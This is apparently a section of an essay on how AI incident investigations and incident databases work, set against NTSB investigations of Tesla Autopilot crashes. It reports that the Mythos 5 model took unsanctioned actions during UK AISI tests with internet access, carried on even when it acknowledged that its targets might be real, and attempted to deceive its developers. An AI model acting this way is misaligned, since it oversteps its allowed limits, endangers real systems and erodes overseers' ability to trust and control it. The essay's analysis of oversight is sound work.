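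### How investigations go wrong

Investigators know the outcome of an incident, which the operators could not, so decisions that were ordinary at the time can look foolish in hindsight. AISI's decision to allow internet access now seems reckless, but 112 of its 122 runs stayed within bounds. It is more useful to know AISI's own explanation, which is that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not review the decision quickly enough as models improved. Testers could prevent this by giving every such permission an expiry date.

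Hindsight can also distort judgements about a model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. This is a good check because the copies did not know what had happened, but they also lacked the original prompt. A sensible reader who had been told there was no internet connection would interpret the same evidence differently, so the gap overstates the model's bias. The replays are stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 carried on even when it acknowledged that its targets might be real.

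Investigators may also own the system they are investigating. Anthropic first diagnosed an operational failure, which was a more comfortable finding for a company that sells the model. In September, it explained that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but outsiders had no way to correct it sooner. UK AISI named its own choices among the causes and paused its highest-risk tests. It also announced, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made enough progress to resume most of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work.

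Each organisation could examine only part of the system. AISI had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the training and found no single root cause, but no outsider has published a check of that finding. Both have turned to METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. This is an improvement, but METR's access depends on a contract with the company under investigation, whereas the NTSB can demand records by law.

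An investigation's recommendations may not be binding. The NTSB, for example, cannot order a company to change its product. It sent its 2017 recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers, and nearly two and a half years later its chairman said that only Tesla had not replied. Meanwhile, in March 2019, another Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

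AI testing has even less follow-up. The Record reports that the incidents raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and whether the industry's containment is adequate. AISI has advised other testers to justify each decision to allow internet access and to monitor tests as they run, but testers are free to ignore this advice. US law requires the Department of Transportation to answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. Governments could similarly require AI developers to answer recommendations without forcing developers to adopt them.

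Investigations can influence decisions even without legal force. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of these incidents, but it still released the model.

### What incident databases can add

A database lets analysts notice the same hazard in several places. Irregular, AISI, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had related trouble within a few months, so Irregular's misconfiguration looks like more than a local mistake. An analyst mapping a new test could search for such cases and add "connects a test machine to the internet" to the list of control actions.

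The public AI Incident Database covers AISI's tests in *Incident 1633*. The entry lists the models, the number of unsanctioned actions and the attempts to deceive developers, and records no known harm. It dates the start to 26 July 2026, a day later than AISI does. Such entries summarise what others have reported and do not replace an investigation.

Counting entries in an incident database can also mislead. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Anthropic's first review found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence of which organisation was more careful, because AISI counted runs of a hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access. A database that records each review as one incident omits how many runs were exposed to the hazard.

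Organisations that search hardest for incidents may look the worst, because a company that never looked would have a clean record. Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first review and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Incident databases would be more useful to investigators if each entry listed the constraint that failed, who could have enforced it, how many runs or users were exposed, and whether anyone had acted on the recommendations. With that last field, a reader in 2018 could have seen, months before the second truck crash, that Tesla had not responded to the NTSB's recommendations.
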